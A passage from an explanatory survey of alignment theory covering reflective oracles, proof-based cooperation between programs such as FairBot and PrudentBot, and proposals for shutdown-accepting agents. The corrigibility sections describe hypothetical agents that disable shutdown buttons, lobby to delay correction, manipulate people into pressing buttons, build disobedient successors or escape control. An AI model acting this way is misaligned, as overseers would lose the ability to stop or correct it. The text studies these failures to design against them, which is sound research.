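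Agents that use Thompson sampling avoid this trap. Such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then picks again. If every agent does this, then for any chosen margin, the probability that each one is playing within that margin of its best response tends to 1. Jan Leike proved the multi-agent results in a doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

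### Closing the gaps

The 2016 paper stated without proof that its class also satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's original conditions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Ordinary Bayesian players who know the repeated game converge to approximate equilibrium without Thompson sampling.

John Nachbar's theorems of 1997 and 2005, which had seemed to rule this out, don't apply to the reflective class. They assume that every randomising strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart, also in the class, that makes only moves the randomising strategy makes with at least some fixed probability. One strategy in the reflective class has no such counterpart. In round t, it does the opposite of what the oracle predicts for the t-th program on a list. Every deterministic strategy in the class is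 on that list, so in some round it makes a move that the contrary strategy never makes in that round.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 objection is harder to dismiss. They add a tiny random amount to each payoff. In matching pennies, a rational player randomises only if both actions have exactly the same expected value, and after this change the values are almost never equal. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make the two values exactly equal. That answers the theorem, but the equality then depends on how the oracle fills in probabilities for programs that never stop, which is an odd reason for a person to randomise.

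*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses the same class to study learning when only part of a sequence follows a rule. Suppose every even bit repeats the bit before it and the odd bits follow no pattern. The reflective predictor always learns this rule, but the standard universal predictor can fail to, for the same reason that the agent that predicts its own actions can fail in the world that repeats them.

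The proof uses a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule on even bits and copies the reflective predictor on odd ones. A program with the oracle can compute the hybrid, so the hybrid belongs to the class and has some positive weight, say 1/1,000. The predictor must always give the observed sequence at least 1/1,000 of the probability the hybrid gives it. Each time the predictor gives only 50% to an even bit that the hybrid predicts with certainty, the ratio of the predictor's probability to the hybrid's halves. Ten halvings would take the ratio below 1/1,000, so this can happen at most nine times. A similar argument covers rules that only limit a probability, such as "the next bit is 1 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.7".

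*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to define agents that predict their own actions together with their observations. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent. The agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do, so it can cooperate with an exact copy of itself in a single prisoner's dilemma. The agents of 2015 consider only what an action causes, so they would defect. Reflective oracles are compatible with both ways of choosing, so they don't determine what a rational agent should do.

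### Which oracle?

All these theorems require the agents to share one oracle. If one driver's oracle predicts that everyone will keep left and the other's predicts that everyone will keep right, each driver chooses sensibly given the prediction, and they crash. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify for separate players. They speculate that it may suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for one agent that predicts itself and its environment.

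Reflective oracles can differ even more in how they treat programs that never stop. If a program runs forever without consulting the oracle, the oracle can assign any probabilities to its output. So every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, though no single oracle works for all of them. The limit-computable construction picks out one oracle, but which one depends on the order in which it lists queries and tries answers. Wyeth and colleagues leave open whether the grain-of-truth problem has very different solutions.

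The construction does very well on the first of the four questions. It combines optimal choice with accurate prediction of equally powerful agents, which is impossible for deterministic machines and which several theorems had seemed to exclude for large classes of strategies. It also led to a general condition, reflectivity, that takes only a few lines to state and has endless instances. Nothing in the condition is arbitrary, but applying it requires choosing an oracle, and that choice can determine what the agents do. Reflectivity is therefore a principled account of what consistent mutual prediction requires, but not of which consistent predictions agents should make.

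The condition has origins in both the earlier work on the truth predicate and game theory. Christiano worked on both the truth predicate and the oracle, both existence proofs use Kakutani's theorem, and the solution to the grain-of-truth problem came only three years after the truth predicate. But John Nash had already used Kakutani's theorem in 1950 to prove that equilibria exist, and the grain-of-truth problem came from economists. The MIRI researchers' main contribution was to build that kind of fixed point into a machine that other machines can consult. Game theorists have long had trouble saying which of several equilibria rational players should choose, and reflective oracles inherit that problem.

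## Programs that cooperate after reading each other's code

Agents that share a reflective oracle can predict one another, but the first agents of this kind would still defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Programs that read each other's source code can cooperate. At a MIRI workshop in April 2013, researchers studied programs that do this by proving things about each other. The proofs use Löb's theorem, which also stops agents from trusting their successors.

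### Cooperating with an exact copy

Suppose two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate, and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 points and the other gets none. A player gets one more point by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect if they play only once.

Now suppose the players submit programs, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. An attractive program would cooperate with suitable partners, even if they were not exact copies of it. It would also be unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

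Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program with the first two properties. The program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, arrived at the same program from John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He defined a program equilibrium as a choice of programs in which no player can gain by switching to another program. Two copies of this program are in equilibrium because each player gets 2 points, and a player who submits any other program faces defection and gets at most 1.

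Tennenholtz extended the result to every finite game. Any combination of independent strategies is the outcome of some program equilibrium if it gives each player at least the lowest payoff the other players can force on that player. The programs check that all their texts match, and punish any player whose text differs.

If one player adds a single space to the end of the file, the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1 point instead of 2. The same happens if one player translates the program into another language. A programmer could add a list of approved partners, but would have to decide in advance which programs belong on it.

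### FairBot

Two programs that simulated each other would never finish, so FairBot looks for a proof instead. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. Since PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. In its original form, FairBot considers proofs of every length, so no real computer could run it.

Vladimir Slepnev proved in an unpublished draft that FairBot cooperates when it plays against FairBot, even though neither program seems able to choose until the other has. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

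*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) gives a version of the proof that also works for two FairBots with different code. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If B is provable, the first FairBot cooperates, so A is true. In the same way, if A is provable, B is true.
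2. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
3. By step 1, A and B are both true.
4. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore has a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. The result doesn't depend on comparing their code, and it holds even when they use different proof systems, provided every proof in PA is also valid in both. For example, a FairBot whose system includes the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" still cooperates with one whose system includes the axiom "PA is consistent".

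### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and gets 2 points when it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and defend their view with a deliberately silly example. Suppose you have a cold. The virus could have mutated into something worse but didn't, and the payoffs can be arranged so that you and the virus are in a prisoner's dilemma. You still wouldn't infect your friends to repay the virus, because its behavior didn't depend on yours.

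Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent" proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, but only because of the extra axiom. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent PA would prove that DefectBot cooperates, and PA can't prove its own consistency, so PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects. With the extra axiom, the proof takes a few lines.

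Once FairBot has passed the second test, PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that FairBot will, and FairBot cooperates if PA proves that PrudentBot will. Both therefore cooperate, for the same reason that two FairBots do. Two PrudentBots also cooperate, and no program can exploit FairBot or PrudentBot.

### Working out any match in stages

Barasz and colleagues used provability logic to predict the outcomes of such matches without looking for proofs. This logic treats "it is provable that" as a logical symbol with its own laws, including Löb's theorem. They considered modal agents, programs that choose based only on what can be proved about how an opponent behaves towards them and towards simpler modal agents. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. The program that recognises copies is not, because it can treat two programs differently even if they always behave alike.

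A match between modal agents gives two equations, one for each program's choice. Circular equations can have several solutions or none. If two programs copied each other's choice, they could both cooperate or both defect. If one copied while the other did the opposite, no outcome would be consistent. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) studied programs that respond directly to each other's choices in this way. Modal agents respond only to what is provable, and a fixed-point theorem of provability logic guarantees that their equations have exactly one solution.

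We can find the solution in stages numbered from 0, counting a statement as provable at a given stage if it was true at every earlier one. At stage 0 there are no earlier stages, so everything counts as provable. FairBot therefore cooperates with DefectBot at stage 0. DefectBot defects at stage 0, so from stage 1 onwards "DefectBot cooperates" doesn't count as provable and FairBot defects. The actual outcome is the one the stages settle on, so both defect. Two FairBots cooperate at stage 0, and therefore at every later stage.

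A statement about these matches is a theorem of PA if it is true at every stage, and a theorem of PA plus "PA is consistent" if it is true at every stage from 1 onwards. "FairBot defects against DefectBot" is false only at stage 0, so PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to prove it. If PrudentBot used plain PA for both tests, it would defect against FairBot from stage 1 onwards, and FairBot would defect from stage 2 onwards.

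The stages always settle, because a statement that stops counting as provable never counts again and each match involves only finitely many statements. Every match between modal agents is therefore decidable, and two members of the group wrote a computer program that works out the result.

### Proofs of limited length

Critch replaced FairBot's endless search with a search through proofs of at most k characters. The circular reasoning still fits within a large enough limit because of a bounded version of Löb's theorem that he proved. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the proof system proves, for every k, that p(k) is true if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters. Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. In an efficiently designed proof system, f(k) only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k.

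For FairBot, p(k) is "two FairBots with limit k cooperate" and f(k) is k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so the condition holds. The proof fits within the limit because one argument covers all large k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the digits of k.

Critch also found a general condition for cooperation. A program is fair if a sufficiently short proof that its opponent cooperates is always enough to make it cooperate. The permitted length must grow with the program's own limit and with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other if their limits are large enough, however different their code. PrudentBot isn't fair, because it defects against CooperateBot even though it can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate.

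Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, compared the bounded FairBot with CUPOD, a program that seems more cooperative because it defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The same theorem nevertheless implies that two CUPODs defect against each other, since a proof that they defect would make them do so. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot defects against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperates, but could not prove it.

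Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a proof system of their own. Its axioms state that the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" stand for 0 and 1, but not which is which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns FairBot into CUPOD and vice versa, so the two must make opposite choices when they play each other. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot must defect and CUPOD must cooperate.

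The bounded PrudentBot is harder. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to carry over to programs with limited proofs, but PrudentBot has to prove that another program's search fails, and such a proof may be longer than the search allows. For example, suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will itself defect, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof would be wrong. So it defects, but no proof of k characters or fewer shows that it does.

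The original PrudentBot avoids this difficulty by using a stronger system for its second test. Duclaux and colleagues give all their programs the same system, and the outcome of some matches then depends on the open problem of whether such a system can prove, in about n characters, that it contains no contradiction of length n or less.

They also calculated the equilibria of a game in which players choose among eight programs, including the bounded FairBot and CUPOD. In one group of equilibria both players always cooperate, and in another both always defect. In the one remaining equilibrium they choose programs at random and both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player chooses FairBot with probability at least 1/9. When Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which successful programs spread, every population ended in full cooperation.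 The share is about 96% if the matches that depend on the open problem have the opposite outcome.

### Simulating the opponent

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated action. When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, but each simulated program has a probability ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain. With ε = 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and each earlier one copies the program it simulated, so they all cooperate.

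A program that always defects gets 3 points against this one with probability 0.05 and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1.1. Cooperating would have earned it 2, so two copies of Oesterheld's program are in equilibrium. The drawback is that a defector exploits the program one time in twenty, but the program can respond to opponents that are hard to prove anything about, such as large neural networks.

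With three players, this method may never halt. A program that simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε starts nearly two new simulations on average, and each of those starts nearly two more. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) solve this in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to decide how many earlier rounds of an imaginary repeated game to simulate, and passes on a shortened sequence so that the programs it simulates will simulate fewer rounds. The programs can then identify who defected first and punish that player.

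Cooper and colleagues proved that these programs can reach any outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem that gives every player a strictly higher payoff than the others could hold them to. They also proved that without shared random numbers, no program that relies on simulation can reach all of Tennenholtz's outcomes. Which outcomes such programs can reach is still an open question.

### Choosing partners by hand

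In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Critch used a lemma of James Payor's to get cooperation in a group. Each member cooperates if it can prove that if everyone's cooperation is provable, then everyone will cooperate. The lemma states that if □(□x → x) → x is a theorem, then so is x, and the proof is about a third as long as one that uses Löb's theorem. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) adapted the idea into what seemed to be a new FairBot for two players, but its author later recognised it as the original FairBot.

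A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes another fair-minded program, which cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that its opponent cooperates. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot defects against it. In the stage calculation, this program starts to defect against DefectBot only at stage 2, so PrudentBot's single extra axiom isn't enough to prove that it defects. A PrudentBot that also assumed the consistency of PA plus that axiom would cooperate with it.

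Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that PrudentBot would cooperate with more agents if it used a stronger proof system. But no system would let it cooperate with all the agents in a series of ever slower FairBots that they also describe, because any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with those far enough along in the series. They chose one extra axiom because it was enough for PrudentBot to cooperate with FairBot and with itself.

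DefectBot was also chosen by hand, although a modal agent needs some third program for comparison. Suppose an agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot. Then PA also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent. PA proves the same of CooperateBot, so the agent can't tell the two apart and has to cooperate with both. Commenters on the 2026 post called PrudentBot's definition "hacky" because it uses DefectBot and an extra axiom. The post's author proposed a replacement without DefectBot, but then found that even assuming consistency was not enough to prove that the replacement cooperates with FairBot.

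There is also no best program. For any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with every other program. The problem remains even if all the players are modal agents, because whenever two of them behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues thought such opponents unlikely to arise naturally, but had no definition of "naturally" that would exclude them. In games with several good outcomes, programs like FairBot also face a bargaining problem that their proofs don't resolve.

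On the four questions, FairBot does much better than PrudentBot. The earlier program that recognises copies of itself had already combined cooperation with safety. FairBot did so without requiring exact copies, which nobody had proved impossible but nearly everyone Critch asked thought would fail. Little in FairBot is arbitrary, since even the choice of proof system hardly matters. Critch's fairness condition is short, has many instances, and came directly from work on FairBot two years after Barasz and colleagues published the program. The earlier program contributed the setting and an obvious defect to repair, but FairBot came thirty years after McAfee's paper, and its main tool came from logic. Fairness explains when programs that rely on proofs will cooperate. PrudentBot was an attempt to specify which partners deserve cooperation, and no general condition has followed from its two tests.

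## Agents that accept being shut down: many constructions, no agreed theory

FairBot only has to predict another program, while a correctable agent has to let people stop it even when this ruins its plans. Since 2010 researchers have proposed about a dozen constructions for such agents, several with proofs, and they still disagree about how much of the problem remains.

Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to resist being shut down. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The agent has this reason if it foresees that being turned off would set back its goal, even if it has no wish to survive.

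### Five requirements for a shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, reduced the problem to an agent with a shutdown button and two utility functions, which score outcomes by how good they are. One describes the agent's normal goal and the other describes shutting down safely. The task is to combine them so that the agent meets five desiderata:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
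2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds successors and helpers only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Soares and colleagues used the shutdown button as a small model of a larger problem, in which an agent should also avoid deceiving its programmers and report broken safety measures. They didn't expect anyone to fit real agents with such a button.

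They rejected the obvious remedy of penalising deception. An agent that would gain by deceiving people will look for a kind of deception that the penalty doesn't cover, and they thought it unwise to run that search even if it would probably fail. They compared the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread.

Making the agent unsure of what people want is more promising. In a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed in 2017, an agent that tries to serve a person can act, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide. Suppose the agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, acting immediately is worth 2, while waiting is worth 6 if the person knows which case is true and stops the plan only when it is bad.

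But this incentive to wait fades as the agent learns what the plan is worth. Once it is certain that the plan is worth 10, it gains nothing by waiting, and if the person mistakenly stops one good plan in ten, it loses 1 on average by waiting. Soares and colleagues had already described a related failure. An agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

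### Paying the agent to be indifferent

Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from its normal goal and 1 from shutting down, and there is an even chance that somebody will press its shutdown button. The agent can disable the button, which lowers its utility by 1. If it leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it chooses to disable it.

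Making shutdown more attractive can instead give the agent a reason to seek it. If shutdown is worth 20, the agent expects 15 if it leaves the button alone but 20 if it makes sure somebody presses it. An agent that can't reach the button might do something harmful to alarm its programmers into pressing it. Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 works at first, but if the agent then wins a lottery and expects 50 from its normal goal, it has a reason to resist shutdown again.

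Stuart Armstrong's solution, utility indifference, recalculates the balance as the agent goes along. If somebody presses the button, the agent gets the value of shutting down plus a correction:

correction = (expected normal value if nobody presses) − (expected shutdown value if somebody presses)

In the example, the correction is 10 − 1 = 9. If the agent leaves the button alone, it gets 10 whether or not anyone presses it. Disabling the button still gives the agent 9, so it leaves the button alone. After a press, the correction is a fixed amount that no further action can change, so the agent does whatever is best for shutting down.

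Soares and colleagues proved that an agent with this correction won't give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the shutdown button. Until it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it behaves exactly like an agent that has only the normal goal and believes nobody will press it.

That belief leads the agent to build successors that ignore shutdown commands. Suppose it is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop on command would reduce the value of its normal goal from 10 to 9.9. With this feature, shutdown is worth 1, so the correction is 8.9 and the agent gets 9.9 whether or not the button is pressed. Without it, machines that kept running after a shutdown would be a disaster worth −1,000, so the correction is 10 + 1,000 = 1,010 and the agent gets 10 either way. The agent therefore leaves the feature out, because the correction offsets the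 loss from any disaster that follows a button press.

The agent also has a reason to manipulate the button. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Then if the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the expected normal value given no press rises to 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, which violates the third desideratum.

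Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors, according to Soares and colleagues, but the agent still acts as if it held false beliefs and so takes bad gambles.

### Fixed odds

Armstrong's first proposal appeared in a 2010 technical report. *Utility indifference*, an article in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, attributes the proposal's failure to a minus sign. The proposal's correction subtracts the value of shutdown, so anything that makes shutdown go worse increases the correction. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein found the flaw, and the article's advice is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function". Yudkowsky still counted the proposal as progress.

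Another proposal gives the two goals fixed weights, say three-quarters for the normal goal if nobody presses the shutdown button and one-quarter for shutdown if somebody does. The agent then gains nothing by changing the chance of a press, but it can still choose when a press happens. Suppose an asteroid is 99% likely to hit the Earth, and the agent arranges to press the button exactly if it hits. The normal goal is then scored only on cases where the asteroid misses, so it scores very well, although the asteroid is as likely to hit as before.

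Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor tried to correct this by having the agent treat the button press as an outside intervention, so that it learns nothing about asteroids or coins from the press. Arbital suggests that such an agent might misbehave in another way, because it ignores real connections between the button and the rest of the world and may treat what actually happens as nearly impossible.

A variant of fixed weights also handles successors in the simple model. The agent plans as if every situation had the same chance, say 1%, of including a shutdown request. It gains nothing from the arm in the coin example because tails still counts in full. The agent writes the machinery software that stops on command, because that version is worth 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 1, or about 9.8, while the careless version is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −0.1.

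The 1% in effect sets how much the agent will sacrifice to keep its successors obedient, and the desiderata don't specify what it should be. Soares and colleagues had noticed this tension between the fourth and fifth desiderata. An agent that would preserve its shutdown behaviour no matter what might use all its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. With fixed odds, the agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, because it plans as if requests will get through anyway.

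In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed building the agent from two subagents, each of which can veto any plan. One pursues the normal goal and plans as if something had fixed the button in the unpressed position, while the other pursues safe shutdown and plans as if something had fixed it in the pressed position. Neither has a reason to influence the button, and the shutdown subagent has a reason to veto disobedient successors. But each subagent plans for a world in which the button's position doesn't depend on what people want, much like the agents in Olah and Taylor's proposal.

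Laurent Orseau and Armstrong had more success in 2016 with a narrower problem, in which the agent can't modify itself or build successors. In Q-learning, a standard way to train an agent by reward, the agent values each situation by the best it could do from there. An interruption doesn't lower that estimate, so the agent doesn't learn to avoid interruptions. Sarsa, a similar method, uses what the agent actually did next, so the agent can learn to avoid interruptions unless the programmer adjusts the algorithm.

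### The car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) simulated an agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps. At each step it can build ten petrol cars, build ten electric cars, or build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its effort on lobbying. Petrol cars are worth 2 each and electric cars 1. At the end of the sixth step, people will press a button to stop petrol production, after which each petrol car counts as −2.

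The agent obeys the button but lobbies to delay the press. If one round of lobbying delays the press by two steps, the agent can lobby every second step from the sixth onwards, and nobody ever presses the button. It loses one petrol car each time it lobbies, which is a much smaller loss than switching to electric cars.

Changing the rewards can stop the lobbying, but only if the reward is exactly right. In one set of simulations, an electric car built after the button press had to be worth 2. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. People can't wait until the press to choose the value, because the agent would then lobby over their choice. Holtman therefore uses Armstrong's idea and has the agent calculate the balancing value itself when the button is pressed.

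Holtman proves that an agent with this safety layer meets all five desiderata, and a sixth, in a large class of non-hostile universes, which contain nothing strong enough to break the safety features. In these universes, the agent has an incentive to protect the layer. The proofs cover agents that can build new machines and helpers, an advance on the 2015 model. However, the simulated agent doesn't have to learn anything, because it predicts the future by running a perfect copy of its universe.

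Holtman later described an agent that provably meets all the desiderata but is still less corrigible than we would like. This weakens any claim to have solved the problem by meeting them.

### Preferences with gaps

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) instead began by asking which assumptions make the problem hard. Three theorems, more general than those of 2015, show that under mild conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. Agents that discriminate finely enough between outcomes to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later.

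We can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if we are sure that it violates at least one condition of the theorems. Thornley chose to violate completeness, the assumption that when an agent has no preference between two options, any slight improvement to one will make the agent prefer it. If you are exactly indifferent between two jobs, an extra $10 a year for one of them will decide the matter. But if the jobs are in very different careers, you may still have no preference after the extra $10, in which case your preferences have a gap.

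Thornley proposes training agents with a very large gap of this kind. The agent may strongly prefer one possible life to another of the same length, where a life ends at shutdown, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however good or bad they are. The agent must also be unwilling to give up anything to shift the odds between things it has no preference between. For instance, if you don't care which of two hotel rooms you get, you won't bribe the clerk to improve your chances of getting one of them. Together with some technical conditions, these imply that the agent never gives up anything to change how long it will run.

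Suppose an agent that wants paperclips can allow or resist a shutdown. If it allows the shutdown, it has a 0.9 chance of shutting down early with 1 paperclip made and a 0.1 chance of running longer and making 3. Resisting uses up one paperclip's worth of resources but raises the chance of running longer to 0.9, so the agent makes 2 paperclips with probability 0.9 and none otherwise. An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Thornley's agent compares outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 in the shorter run and 3 instead of 2 in the longer run, so it allows the shutdown.

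The agent's preferences among lives of the same length hardly matter, so it can be useful or badly misaligned and still leave the button alone. But the proof only works if resisting makes lives of at least one length worse for the agent and lives of no length better. An agent might build its factory on top of the button because that spot is most convenient. It might also treat surviving an attempt to resist as evidence that it is powerful and will make ten paperclips later instead of two. Thornley replies that extra buttons would deal with accidents like the factory, and that surviving with almost no effort would be even better evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting.

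The theorem doesn't cover successors, but Thornley argues that copying itself is the easiest way for such an agent to get help, and that the copies would have the same preferences. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, objected to an earlier version of the proposal, arguing that a simple money-maximiser might be easier to build than an agent with these unusual preferences. Harms also pointed out that an agent can cause a catastrophe without resisting shutdown, for instance by burning the biosphere for energy. Thornley regards the proposal as a third line of defence, for when attempts to give an agent good goals and an aversion to resisting shutdown have both failed.

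In 2025 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents this way. They reduced an agent's reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and hid its earlier choices from it so that it had to choose at random. They report that the method worked well in this setting.

### Refusing for free

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives a method for turning almost any goal into one that accepts updates, with shutdown as a special case. The agent can refuse any update without penalty. Its reward for an action is the long-run value it predicts under its original goal, assuming it refuses all updates. It gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus for accepting. The agent cares only about its immediate reward, which already includes this long-run prediction.

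In the example with the button, the original goal gives 10 for leaving the button alone and refusing to shut down, and 9 for disabling it. With a bonus of 1 for accepting, the agent has four options:

| | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 11 |
| Disable the button | 9 | 10 |

Disabling the button is pointless when refusing is free, and refusing means giving up the bonus. The agent leaves the button alone and accepts.

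The arm in the coin example doesn't help this agent either, because Hudson's reward is based on what to expect if the agent ignores any press, and the coin still lands tails half the time. Armstrong's correction is based on what to expect given that nobody presses, and that condition makes heads more likely once the arm is in place.

Hudson proves that under the new goal, the agent never gains by giving up reward to avoid updates, and that it performs as well as before until the first signal arrives. The original goal must not reward the agent for preserving that goal, and the agent's environment must not react differently to different goals. If the agent can block updates without losing reward, the new goal gives it no reason not to, so disrupting the signalling system must reduce its reward.

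For successors, Hudson uses a model that the paper calls more stylised. It assumes that the actions that create disobedient agents are known, and it penalises those actions heavily enough to rule them out. The agent can also refuse updates on behalf of all its successors, so it has no reason to prefer disobedient ones. This works only if somebody can identify the forbidden actions, and Hudson says that deciding what counts as a successor needs further research.

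Hudson tested the idea in two small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to cross a tile that sent a legitimate shutdown signal 90% of the time. Agents with transformed rewards accepted shutdown in 89% and 92% of tests in two versions of the world, about as often as the signal came. Ordinary agents did so less than 10% of the time. When agents couldn't refuse shutdown, 80% of them in one version of the world avoided it by pressing a button that disabled the tile.

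In the other experiment, picking certain unripe fruit could trigger a change of goal. Transformed agents accepted at least 95% of the updates, even where fruit was scarce. Agents given a large reward for being updated accepted nearly as many where fruit was plentiful, but only 74% where it was scarce. Hudson hasn't shown that the method works for large language models.

The paper also criticises Thornley's proposal because an agent that ignores how its choices affect its chances of running longer may give a lot of weight to very unlikely events. Suppose a risky method would alarm the agent's owners into shutting it down 999 times in 1,000, but would be worth 100 if they left it running, compared with 10 for the alternative. The agent compares what each method is worth if it keeps running, without accounting for how unlikely that is, so it may choose the risky method even though it will almost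 certainly be shut down before it achieves anything.

### Putting obedience first

All these constructions begin with an ordinary goal and try to stop it from interfering with shutdown. *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) instead argues that an agent should have corrigibility as its only goal. The agent would be useful because the people in charge could tell it what to do, and it would have no other goal to protect. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies this idea to the large general-purpose models that companies now build.

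Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically as a measure of how much power the AI gives a person. The measure compares two imagined cases and rates both outcomes by the same randomly chosen set of values. The person acts on those values in the first case and on different values in the second. The AI's score is the first outcome's rating minus the second's, so the AI can raise its score by making the second outcome worse. If the ratings are 10 and 2, the score is 8, but if the AI lowers the second rating to −1,000, the score rises to 1,010.

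An AI that knows what the person really values can tell the cases apart, because the person's actions match those values only in the second case. People's actions usually match their values, so in practice the AI would ruin the world. Harms found the mistake in 2025 and discarded the formula. Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had found the same kind of mistake in Armstrong's proposal, which also put a minus sign in front of something people value.

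Harms still favours the informal idea, partly because an agent that is nearly corrigible might help its makers correct it. But Harms now thinks the makers may run out of visible faults to fix long before the agent is reliable. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave better on an early attempt. When Harms spoke to Wilbin for a podcast in October 2025, there had been essentially no empirical work on the idea.

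Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, drop the third desideratum and make shutdown the agent's goal. If such an agent learns to escape human control, it will presumably use that ability to press its own shutdown button, which would also warn its makers. Goldstein and Robinson accept that the agent might manipulate people into shutting it down, but consider this risk fairly minor.

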